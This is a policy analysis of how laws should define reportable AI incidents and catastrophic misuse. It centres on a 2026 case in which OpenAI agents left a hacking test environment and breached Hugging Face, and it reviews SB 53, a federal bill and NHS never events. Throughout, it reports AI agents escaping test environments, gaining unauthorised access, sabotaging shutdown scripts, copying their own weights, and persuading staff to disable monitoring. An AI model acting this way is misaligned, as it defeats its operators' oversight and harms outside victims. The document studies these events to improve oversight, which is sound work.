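# Defining reportable AI incidents and catastrophic misuse: past events or functional criteria

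## What these definitions decide, and the two ways to write them

Several governments now require the companies that build the most capable AI systems to report certain incidents to a public authority, and each requirement needs a definition of the incidents it covers. Laws and company policies meant to prevent the worst deliberate uses of AI also need to define which uses count as catastrophic. Drafters can base either definition on past events or on general criteria about an event's effects, how it comes about and the intent behind it. Their choice affects which events authorities learn about.

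Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on a computer in steps, with little or no supervision.) OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and the agents went to Hugging Face for the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, lists unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. By then the company had informed law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. A security alert at OpenAI followed on 19 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its staff made the connection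 on 20 July and the company disclosed its part on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from OpenAI's own presentation of the affair that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

Whether OpenAI had to tell a regulator about the breach depended on the wording of the law in each place. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, records that California officials said the breach fell short of the state's threshold for mandatory reports, while OpenAI did notify the European Union authorities. If Hugging Face's alarm had failed, OpenAI alone would have decided whether to tell California officials.

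The wording of a definition also determines when the duty to report begins. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI dates the earliest to late May, when an internal team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules of its environment. If a law required developers to report any agent that gets past the limits its operator set, the duty would have arisen then. A law that covers only intrusions into someone else's system could not have applied before 9 July, when an agent took control of an application that a customer of another cloud company was running. That was about six weeks later, and two days before the breach of Hugging Face.

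### Incidents and misuse

A reportable incident has already happened, and someone inside a company has a few days to decide, usually from incomplete facts, whether it fits the definition. Catastrophic misuse is deliberate human use of an AI system to cause harm on a mass scale. Laws and policies try to prevent this class of harm, which may never have happened. Drafters can test a definition of incidents against past ones, but they have almost no record against which to test a definition of catastrophic misuse. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions a $25.6 million fraud and help with planning explosives attacks among the harms to which AI systems have contributed. These are serious crimes, but they fall far short of mass casualties.

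California's law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has separate reporting duties for catastrophic risks and for incidents that have already happened. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes one duty to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and another to report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. But the law's definitions overlap, because one of the four kinds of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). A definition of "catastrophic" that is too narrow would therefore also narrow what developers must report as incidents.

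The Hugging Face breach belongs with the incidents. OpenAI writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed", and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the post-mortem as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". "Control incident" is a fitting name for such an event, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set. But on 16 July nobody at Hugging Face could have known that no human had directed the actions. The company wrote then of an attacker who might have been using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable model that had none. Either way, a person would have been behind the breach, and it would have counted as misuse. Five days later it counted as a control incident, although the damage was the same.

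Under a clause based on human intent, the answer would have reversed between 16 July and 21 July. A clause based on effect would have given the same answer on both dates, and Hugging Face could have applied it from its own logs. But a definition based only on effect groups crimes with malfunctions, though crimes call for policing and malfunctions for engineering. This is probably acceptable for a reporting duty, since the authority can separate the two later, but a definition of misuse has to include intent, because an event without it isn't misuse.

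Definitions differ in how far an event must progress before it counts as an incident. Wei and Heim distinguish a hazard (a faulty condition in a system), a situation (the faulty system comes into contact with the outside world), a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) and a harm event. Their working definition of an incident covers near misses and harm events, though they acknowledge that it is not ready for use in a law as it stands. Many official definitions start at a later stage. Sidhu and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as counting mainly harm that has occurred, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes "near harm" events. They add that the European, Californian and New York laws each define their own narrower term instead of the plain word "incident".

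### Five ways to write the clause

The wordings below are invented. Each completes the sentence "A developer shall report ..."

| Form | Invented clause |
|---|---|
| Named event | "... any event like the Hugging Face breach of July 2026." |
| Description copied from an event | "... any case in which AI agents under a cybersecurity test leave their test environment and take data or credentials from a platform that hosts AI models." |
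| Closed list of event types | "... (a) a death, (b) the theft of a model, or (c) an AI agent's entry into an outside computer system without the owner's permission, and nothing else." |
| Numerical threshold | "... any event in which its AI system causes five deaths or $10 million in damage." |
| General functional test | "... any event in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operator set and so causes, or could foreseeably have caused, serious harm to others." |

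The breach meets the named event, the copied description and item (c) of the list with little room for argument. The threshold is harder to apply because Hugging Face reported no deaths and put no dollar figure on the damage. Someone would have had to estimate the cost of the rebuilt servers, the replaced credentials and the outside forensic specialists before anyone knew whether the duty to report applied. Under the general test, the agents plainly acted outside their limits, but people would argue about whether "serious" applied.

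The clauses also give different results in new cases. Suppose an agent that does the bookkeeping for a medical supplier enters a hospital's records system and copies patient files. The closed list covers this, but the copied description does not, because nobody was testing the agent and a hospital does not host AI models. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether it is "like" the Hugging Face breach. In another case, an agent might persuade an employee by e-mail to switch off the software that monitors it, after which nothing else happens. Neither the list nor the threshold covers this, because the agent has entered no outside system, killed no one and caused no financial loss. Only the general test could cover it, and only if someone concludes that serious harm could foreseeably have followed.

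A definition of catastrophic misuse can take the same five forms, but a drafter who wants to name or copy a past case of deliberate harm on a mass scale would probably have to borrow one from outside AI.

In a closed list, nothing outside the list counts, but the items themselves can be either functional criteria or descriptions of past events. The three items in the invented list are functional criteria. Each depends on what an event does, names no past event and copies no details from one, and would read the same if the breach of July 2026 had never happened. A drafter could also fill a closed list with nothing but copied descriptions, such as agents under test that raid a model-hosting platform or a chatbot that invents a court case, and that list would be entirely case-specific. A clause can be case-specific even when its language sounds general. The copied description in the table contains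 no proper name, yet almost every limit in it comes from a single week in July.

### Rules and standards

Legal theory describes a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anybody acts, and a court or agency settles what a standard required afterwards. A rule typically takes more effort to create, because someone must find out beforehand which speeds are dangerous on which roads. A standard tends to take more effort to use, because every driver and every court has to work out what is reasonable. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act on a rule than on a standard if they can easily find out what the rule requires.

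Lawmakers pay to draft a law once, but applying it costs money with each event, so the better choice depends on how often similar events recur. In a hypothetical case, a precise trigger (a rule setting out exactly which conditions make an event reportable) costs $600,000 more to write than a vague one (a standard), in engineers' time and public consultation. The standard costs $4,000 more per event, in legal advice for the company and staff time at the agency. The rule is then cheaper overall only if more than 150 events arise while it is in force, since 150 times $4,000 is $600,000.

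The events must be similar because a rule saves money only on those its drafters worked out in advance. It would never recover its cost on a thousand AI failures that had nothing in common. Break-ins by agents may be becoming a recognisable kind of event. Besides the Hugging Face breach, GovAI lists agents that infiltrated other companies from test environments and an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. When OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged the Hugging Face breach, it expected such incidents to "become more commonplace". But AI changes so fast that a precise trigger may soon be out of date. At 50 similar events a year, the trigger in the example must stay apt for three years to pay for itself, and it is hard to say whether any precise description of AI behaviour would last that long.

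Under a reporting duty, the company applies the definition to itself before any official sees the facts. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) argues that when only the regulated party knows what compliance would cost it, standards leave room for strategic behaviour that rules avoid. An AI developer is in a similar position. It holds the logs and knows what a report would cost, and it can in good conscience read a word like "serious" in whichever way is convenient.

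A company acting in good faith could also fail to report under the general test. According to OpenAI, one team noticed trouble in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that agents were passing messages to one another. An engineer can easily check whether an agent reached the internet without permission. Judging whether the events could foreseeably have led to serious harm requires someone who has connected what different people know, and nobody at OpenAI had done that by early July. The general test would have covered the May events on a fair reading, but it might still have produced no report.

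The distinction between rules and standards is different from the distinction between case-specific and functional definitions. The $10 million threshold is both a rule and a functional criterion, since it depends on an event's effect. "Any event like the Hugging Face breach" is case-specific, but it is also a standard, because somebody must decide afterwards which events are similar enough to count. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) similarly separates how detailed a law is from when that detail is supplied. When a short rule fits its purpose badly, which is a common complaint about rules, the cause is its lack of detail. Lawmakers willing to work out more detail can write a rule that tracks its purpose closely, at least for the events they can foresee.

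### Counting misses and needless reports

A trigger can be over-inclusive, covering events it was not meant to cover, or under-inclusive, missing events it was meant to cover. Narrower wording usually reduces over-inclusion but increases under-inclusion. A hypothetical example shows one way to calculate how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

Suppose 1,000 events occur in a year and 20 of them matter, meaning that an authority that knew all the facts would want to hear about them. A narrow trigger like the copied description above picks out 10 events, 8 of which matter. A broad trigger like the general functional test picks out 200, 18 of which matter.

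| | Narrow trigger | Broad trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 10 | 200 |
| Events that matter, reported | 8 | 18 |
| Events that matter, missed | 12 | 2 |
| Needless reports | 2 | 182 |

The narrow trigger looks excellent to the official who reads the reports, because four in five are worth reading. But it misses 12 of the 20 events that matter, and the official has no way of knowing that. The broad trigger misses only two, but more than nine in ten of its reports are not worth reading.

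Write M for the cost of a miss and F for the cost of a needless report. The narrow trigger costs 12M + 2F and the broad one 2M + 182F. The broad trigger is the better one when

12M + 2F > 2M + 182F,

which reduces to 10M > 180F, or M > 18F. In words, going broad buys ten fewer misses for 180 more needless reports, and the purchase makes sense if a miss costs more than 18 times as much as a needless report. If a needless report wastes $5,000 of staff time on the two sides together, the break-even cost of a miss is $90,000.

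Where catastrophe is possible, the $90,000 bar is higher than it seems, because M is the value of what the authority could have done with the report, and most reports, even of events that matter, prevent nothing. If one report in 10,000 would let the authority avert a $1 billion loss, each miss costs $100,000 on average, and the broad trigger is slightly better. If the figure is one in 20,000, the broad trigger is worse. Nobody can currently measure such a small probability for AI incidents, so an advocate of either trigger can choose one that gives the answer they want. The break-even ratio also rises when events that matter are rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 events mattered and both triggers caught the same shares as before, the ratio would roughly double, to about 36.

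The calculation also assumes that someone reads every report. Suppose the agency has staff to read only 100 reports a year, picked at random. Under the narrow trigger, it still reads all 10. Under the broad one, it reads half of the 200 and finds, on average, 9 of the 18 that matter. It therefore misses 11 of the original 20, compared with 12 under the narrow trigger. The broad wording now yields only one extra discovery for the same 180 needless reports, and the break-even ratio rises from 18 to 180. An agency that could quickly sort reports by urgency would do better. Still, a broad definition with a small staff can produce results close to those of a narrow definition while imposing a much greater burden.

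A definition must also settle how many incidents a series of events contains. Sidhu and colleagues list two open problems: when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. OpenAI's timeline runs from a first stray message between agents on 12 May to the alert of 19 July. When the company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the events, it limited their analysis to 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. If a definition treats the whole affair as one incident, a company can file a single report, perhaps early and with little information. If it counts every unauthorised act by every agent separately, the same affair could produce enough reports to occupy an agency for a year, adding to the table's column of needless reports without providing new information.

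The cost of a needless report also depends on what the authority does with reports. Wei and Heim distinguish systems meant for learning from systems meant to hold companies to account, and note that few systems in practice manage both, because the two aims often call for opposite designs. In a system built for learning, a needless report takes only a little time to write and read. If each report may open an investigation, the company will want its lawyers to review every sentence, and the cost may rise from $5,000 to $50,000. Under the same definition and at the original ratio of 18, a miss must then cost more than $900,000 for the broad trigger to be worthwhile.

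## The case for definitions tied to known events

A company with only a few days to decide whether to report an incident needs to know in advance which events count. If the law describes something that has already happened, an engineer can compare the company's logs with a case whose facts are public. This is the first argument for definitions tied to known events, and lawyers have debated it since long before AI.

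### Fair notice

Under the legality principle, the state may punish only conduct that the law had already made an offence, in terms clear enough for people to recognise it. The European Court of Human Rights applied this principle in *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), after Greek courts convicted a Jehovah's Witness of proselytism, which the statute defined loosely. The Court found a breach of his religious freedom but rejected his complaint about vagueness, because published Greek decisions had already clarified what the offence covered. A new law on AI incidents has no such decisions to clarify it, but a description of known events can help show what it covers until courts have interpreted it.

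The United States has a related vagueness doctrine, under which courts strike down criminal laws that ordinary people cannot understand or that invite arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a statute that imposed longer sentences on people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The statute's definition of a violent felony named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any crime that presents "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". After trying four times to settle what the added clause meant, the Court struck it down but left the named crimes in force.

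That clause closely resembles "could foreseeably have caused serious harm", but the case is of limited help against such a trigger because judges had to apply the clause to an imagined typical version of each crime, whatever the defendant had actually done. A reporting duty applies to real events, and the Court said that it did not doubt laws that apply a word like "substantial" to real conduct. American courts also tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses, which can take advice or ask the regulator. A general trigger would therefore probably survive a challenge. The remaining objections concern fairness and behaviour, because a company that cannot tell what the law requires may report everything, or report nothing and hope it has complied.

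### Records, agreement and comparison

A known event also gives an authority evidence to check. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, it leaves traces both in the developer's records and in the other company's, which the developer doesn't control. Hugging Face, for example, found the July breach in its own logs. By contrast, the only evidence that an agent exceeded its operator's limits may be in the operator's files.

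Legislators can often agree that a particular event should always be reported while disagreeing about the principle behind it. States that could not agree on a definition of terrorism still signed treaties against hijacking after a series of hijackings. The Federation of American Scientists notes that there is no universally accepted definition of an AI safety incident. Its proposed national reporting hub would use general definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the Federation expects better categories to emerge once the reports are in. This supports basing categories on cases, though the hub would need a broad definition at the start to collect them.

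Reports of similar events are also easier to compare. If six developers each report a break-in, the authority can compare how each agent got out, who noticed and how long it took. If they were asked to report anything "serious" instead, one report may concern a chatbot's medical advice and another a stolen model, so the total number of reports would be of little use.

### OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53

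On 21 August 2026, less than six weeks after the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Its global affairs team made the request in a LinkedIn post, which Politico reported the same day. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law.

The post, which Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes at length, proposes that developers monitor their most advanced models for "potential serious incidents" during training and evaluation. It limits that phrase to behaviour that could get past an outside party's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". Nearly every element of this definition matches something that happened in July.

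| Element of the wording | In the Hugging Face breach | What the element leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A model under training or evaluation | OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability | The same conduct by a model already in customers' hands |
| Conduct that "could" have the stated effects | The agents succeeded | Very little, since failed attempts can count |
| Bypassing a third party's security controls | The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | An escape that stays within the developer's own network |
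| Compromising the third party's confidential information | The agents reached internal datasets and credentials | Sabotage that exposes no secrets |

Because "and" joins the last two elements, conduct must meet both to fall within the definition. Suppose an agent under test breaks into a hospital's network and deletes its backups without being able to read them. It has bypassed the hospital's controls but compromised no confidential information, so the definition doesn't cover its conduct. The definition also excludes an agent that copies patient files from a server somebody left open, because that agent has bypassed no controls. Changing "and" to "or" would cover both cases.

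Still, the wording is much broader than a description of the breach. It does not refer to cybersecurity tests, groups of agents or platforms that host AI models. Engadget reports that Anthropic's Claude models also left their test environments and infiltrated three outside organisations, and those intrusions would fit the wording if confidential information was at stake. The agent's takeover of another cloud customer's application on 9 July would very likely fit too. The late May incident in which an agent reached the internet probably would not, because no third party's defences were involved. An attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project probably would not either, because the code is already public.

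A duty to watch for this conduct would not by itself require developers to report it to the state. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, presents OpenAI's request as going beyond reporting because developers would have to watch for the conduct while they build a model. But unless legislators also added the conduct to SB 53's list of critical safety incidents, a developer could detect and record a break-in without telling the state.

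OpenAI said it aimed to raise "the safety and security bar across the industry", and presented state laws as a possible basis for a national standard while there is no federal framework. A year earlier, in August 2025, its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* had instead warned against duplicative state rules and against laws that would leave California behind other states. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports the view of Darren Kimura, a chief executive, that costly safeguards could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors may be unable to afford them.

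Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks that settling for this narrower law was a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). He had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. His complaint is relevant to any definition based on one event, especially when the company behind the event proposes the wording. OpenAI had already disclosed the breach, so it had little to lose by making such breaches a legal category. An honest company might choose the same wording because it describes the danger the company knows best, but legislators would still need to ask what the wording leaves out.

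### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a federal reporting bill on 25 June 2026, about two weeks before the breach. According to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, he did so because the United States had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers the law covers. Those developers would have seven days to report once they know, or reasonably believe, that "reportable activity" has occurred.

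The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), lists seven categories of such activity. Some describe things that had already happened by June 2026, often only in tests, while others describe things that had not yet happened. Palisade Research, for example, reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down, and Apollo Research found in 2024 that some models tried to copy what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. Outside tests, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023, and Anthropic disclosed in late 2025 that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage.

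| Category | What a developer would report | Basis in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Behaviour that suggests a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access | Recorded, mostly in tests |
| B | Theft of weights, credible attempts at it, or a model's own attempt to move weights out | Leaks by people recorded; attempts by models recorded only in tests |
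| C | Capabilities that could materially help attacks on important software or infrastructure | Smaller attacks recorded; harm on the feared scale anticipated |
| D | A model's ability, unprompted, to speed up or automate AI research | Anticipated; models already helped with research, but at people's request |
| E | Capabilities that could help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | Some help with explosives recorded; the rest mostly anticipated |
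| F | A serious event of types A to E that only luck or an outsider prevented | Anticipated |
| G | Anything else the Secretary adds by rule | Left open |

The categories nearest to recorded events are not always the easiest to apply. Evidence that someone has stolen a model's weights is fairly plain, but under category A, a developer must decide what a model is "attempting" to do. Category C may be harder still. Two competent teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it "could materially enable" attacks at a scale that "could pose serious risks". The bill allows penalties of up to $2 million and counts each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence, so a developer that misreads the clause for 30 days could in principle owe up to $60 million. The fair-notice argument is strong here. The bill partly addresses it by requiring the Secretary to minimise unnecessary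 ambiguity in the regulations, which leaves Commerce to define much of what is reportable.

On the better reading, category A would have required OpenAI to report the breach two weeks later, because the agents gained unauthorised access to systems, which the category names. But the bill exempts behaviour that meets three conditions together: an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour was its sole cause, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act once deployed. OpenAI was running an evaluation of hacking, with models that were not serving customers in that test. The evaluation was surely not designed to elicit an attack on a real company, but OpenAI could have argued that it was designed to elicit hacking, and that agents which hunt for test answers reveal little about agents at ordinary work.

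OpenAI's August wording leaves no room for that argument, because it expressly covers models under training or evaluation. Perhaps the best practical reason to draft from events is that they can reveal the dangers of a rule that seemed sensible. In June, exempting tests looked like a good way to avoid needless reports, but after July it was clear where the exemption was dangerous. The older bill handles the late-May episode better, however, because an agent that gets around its environment's restrictions fits "circumvent safeguards" whether or not it affects an outside company, though the same exemption applies.

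The bill has made little progress. As of July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed Moran as the only sponsor, a referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and no amendments.

### Never events in the English NHS

English hospitals have much longer experience with a closed list. In 2009 the National Patient Safety Agency, which then collected reports of medical errors in the National Health Service (NHS), named eight "never events", including surgery on the wrong part of the body and instruments left inside a patient. Under the criteria in later editions, a type of event qualifies only if staff can easily recognise it, national guidance provides safeguards strong enough to make it wholly preventable, and there is evidence that it has happened before.

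The list made classification much easier. A swab left inside a patient after an operation counts even if surgeons remove it without lasting injury, so nobody has to argue about how serious the harm was. The NHS can publish counts by type and by hospital, and a hospital can see whether its record on wrong-site surgery is unusual. Comparing totals over time is harder because a change may reflect only a change in the list, which grew to 25 types in 2011, shrank to 14 in 2015 and had 16 in the 2018 edition.

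Official reviews found little wrong with how the list identified events, but they questioned whether the events were preventable. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, reported in *Opening the door to change* (2018) that never events continued to occur and that staff struggled to put safety guidance into practice in a complicated system. In 2021 the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which investigated accidents in the NHS, concluded that several of the most common types lacked strong safeguards and recommended taking such events off the list. The NHS removed wrong tooth extraction from the list that year. It had dropped financial penalties in 2018, partly because they encouraged blame. In February 2024 NHS England opened a consultation on whether to keep, change or abolish the framework, with the amended 2018 list still in force.

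For AI, the most important fact about never events may be that the NHS also had a general reporting system. In the late 2010s, NHS staff filed about two million safety incident reports a year in a national database, compared with fewer than 500 never events. The list of never events could be narrow because the general reports supplied evidence for adding new types, and authorities could still learn of unlisted accidents. If a closed list were the only reporting duty for AI, there would be no general reports to serve these purposes.

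### If the next event is different

The main objection to these definitions is that they cover repeats of past events but miss new kinds. OpenAI's wording would cover a second Hugging Face breach but not an agent that wrecks a hospital's backups. Defenders reply that a legislature can amend a list, and that adding items as they prove necessary is better than burdening everybody with a vague duty from the start.

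The strength of the reply depends on how quickly amendments come. California's legislative session ended on 31 August (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*), ten days after OpenAI's request. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that the governor had turned to his agencies instead. His expert panel published its proposals on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. It adds that legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. No amendment to SB 53's definition of an incident appears to have been made by that date. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows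 Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once in office. It also reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, wants a special session or action under existing powers.

An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, nearly 18 months after the breach. An urgency bill can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but not of the definition of an incident.

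If a new kind of serious event appears every T months and the law takes L months to add it, the list will be missing about L/T kinds on average. With a hypothetical new kind every six months and a delay of 18 months, three are missing. If an agency could add items in three months, the average would fall to one half. Category G of the Moran bill would let an agency add items, but federal rules usually require public notice and comment and often take a year or more. Even the NHS, which could change its list without legislation, went three or four years between some editions. New kinds of events could also appear more often than every six months. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which prints the governor's announcement, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere, but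 those may all be one kind.

The calculation also assumes that legislators learn of an event as soon as it happens. A closed list doesn't ensure this, because nobody has to report an event that isn't on it. In July the victim raised the alarm, but when an agent quietly misleads the staff who supervise it, there is no outside victim to do so, and its developer might be the only party that ever knows. Defenders of closed lists can reasonably answer that break-ins, thefts and outages tend to become known without a reporting requirement, and a list that is a year or two out of date may be tolerable for such events. That argument is much weaker when the first event of its kind could kill thousands of people, because the list would be amended only after the deaths.

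## The case for functional criteria

A functional criterion can cover an event that nobody has seen before. If the duty to report depends on whether an AI system acted outside its operator's limits and could foreseeably have caused serious harm, nobody has to amend a list before the duty applies to the first agent that misleads its supervisors. This matters especially in AI because developers can release several new models in the roughly 18 months that an ordinary California amendment would take.

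Public health rules have already moved from a list to general criteria. Under the old International Health Regulations, governments had to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which appeared in China in late 2002, was not on the list. Governments adopted new regulations in 2005. They now answer four general questions about an outbreak, including whether its effects are serious and whether it is unusual, and must notify the WHO if the answer to at least two is yes. These criteria plainly covered the unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan in December 2019. But good criteria do not guarantee prompt reports. The WHO first learned of the Wuhan cases from a notice on the local health authority's website.

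### Early events as a sample

The first events recorded are those that someone was in a position to notice. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of a security company, counts roughly 30 accounts, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, of agents taking unauthorised actions. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. If legislators had drafted only from cases in which a victim raised the alarm, they would have had little reason to consider the rest. The 30 accounts include only what four companies found and chose to publish, and the executive estimates the true number at above 80.

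The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate roughly how much a record leaves out. The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. If a record holds 30 incidents and six kinds appear in it only once, a closed list of every kind on record would have about a one-in-five chance of missing the next incident.

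The method assumes that future incidents will come from the same mix as past ones. New AI abilities change that mix, so the real chance of an incident the list misses is probably higher than the estimate. Defenders of lists could answer that the result depends on how finely one divides incidents into kinds, and that broader items would leave fewer gaps. But an item broad enough to cover unseen events is already close to a functional criterion.

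Another argument for functional criteria is fairness. Suppose one developer's agent breaks into a hospital's network and copies patient files, while another developer's agent phones the records office, poses as a doctor and persuades a clerk to send them. The patients lose the same privacy in both cases. A clause modelled on the Hugging Face breach would cover at most the break-in, while a clause about exposing confidential records would cover both. Developers decide what their products can do and how, so a definition tied to the form of an event gives them some control over their own duties.

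### Effect, conduct, purpose and capability

Functional criteria differ in what someone has to prove, and in how soon anyone can prove it.

| Test | Question to answer | Evidence needed | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | What harm followed? | Medical records, repair costs, victims' logs | Days to years later, mostly outside the developer |
| Conduct | What did the system or its user do? | Records of actions, messages and network traffic | Within minutes, if the developer keeps and checks records |
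| Purpose | What was the person trying to achieve? | Messages, identity, plans, often a police investigation | Weeks or months later, sometimes never |
| Capability | What could the system do if someone tried? | Test results | Before release, if the tests are good enough |

Suppose a chatbot gives a user workable instructions for growing a dangerous bacterium. The developer may have known for months, from its own tests, that the model could do this, and its logs record the answer as soon as the chatbot sends it. The police may need months to find out whether the user is a curious student or is planning a murder. An effect test applies only once somebody falls ill, and by then the evidence is in a hospital that has no reason to contact an AI company.

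*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) criticises the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 for requiring reports, in most cases, only after harm has occurred. It argues for reporting before harm when three conditions hold together: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. The bacterium case meets all three if the instructions work.

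The same paper leaves intent out of its criteria for passing an incident on to other authorities, because officials can rarely determine it when a report first comes in. Intent is even harder to determine when an AI agent acts alone. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) lists "unobservable decision rationales" among the features of AI that existing incident procedures handle badly. Investigators can see what an agent did and sometimes read what it wrote while doing it, but the writing may not show why it acted. Intent is therefore a poor test for reports due by a deadline, although misuse cannot be defined without it.

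Three of the seven categories in the Moran bill are capability tests, which give the earliest warning. However, a test can miss an ability that a determined user would find. A capability also isn't an event, so a developer that reports a capability tells the authority once what might happen with a model, but not how people go on to use it.

### Three definitions compared

Three recent texts combine these tests in different ways. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (May 2024) offers governments a shared, non-binding vocabulary. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines "serious incident" for a legal duty to report. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance on "SI control incidents" from NIST, NSA and CISA, the American agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. "SI" stands for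 super intelligence, which federal agencies now use in place of "AI" because of an executive order, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

| Element | OECD "serious AI incident" | EU "serious incident" | US "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | An event, a circumstance or a series of events | An "incident or malfunctioning" | Significant uninstructed actions |
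| AI involved | One or more systems, through their development, use or malfunction | "An AI system" | One or more agents, in development, evaluation or use |
| Required result | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious violation of rights; serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Nearly the same, but without "communities", and with any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | A breach of the operator's policies, controls or security measures |
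| Link to that result | Direct or indirect | Direct or indirect | The actions themselves "compromise" the limits |
| Human instruction | Irrelevant | Not mentioned | Excludes the event |
| Earlier stage | Hazard | None | Near-miss |

### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD's definition of an "AI incident" has the same structure as its definition of a "serious AI incident" but a lower threshold. It covers any injury or harm to health, any disruption of critical infrastructure, any violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and any harm to property, communities or the environment. An incident can be a "circumstance", which need not have a clear beginning, so a hiring program that rejects older applicants for a year could count as one incident. The definition also includes harm from the "use" of AI as well as its "malfunction",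 so it covers fraud committed with software that works perfectly.

The OECD defines an "AI hazard" as an event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm. Wei and Heim use "hazard" to mean a faulty condition in a system. The OECD's definition is broader, since it includes near misses and dangers that have not yet come close to hurting anyone. That breadth is useful to researchers who collect press reports. As a legal trigger, however, the definition would exclude almost nothing, because developing almost any powerful model could plausibly lead to some injury. A legislature that adopted the OECD's vocabulary would need to decide which hazards are worth reporting.

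### Article 3(49) and "directly or indirectly"

The European definition closely resembles the OECD's, but small differences in wording greatly affect which events count. The Act defines a "serious incident" as an "incident or malfunctioning" with certain results, but does not define "incident". A model that follows a criminal's instructions has arguably not malfunctioned, so whether misuse counts depends on the undefined word. The clause on fundamental rights also omits the word "serious", which the clause on property includes. Read literally, it would cover a single unlawful rejection by a hiring program.

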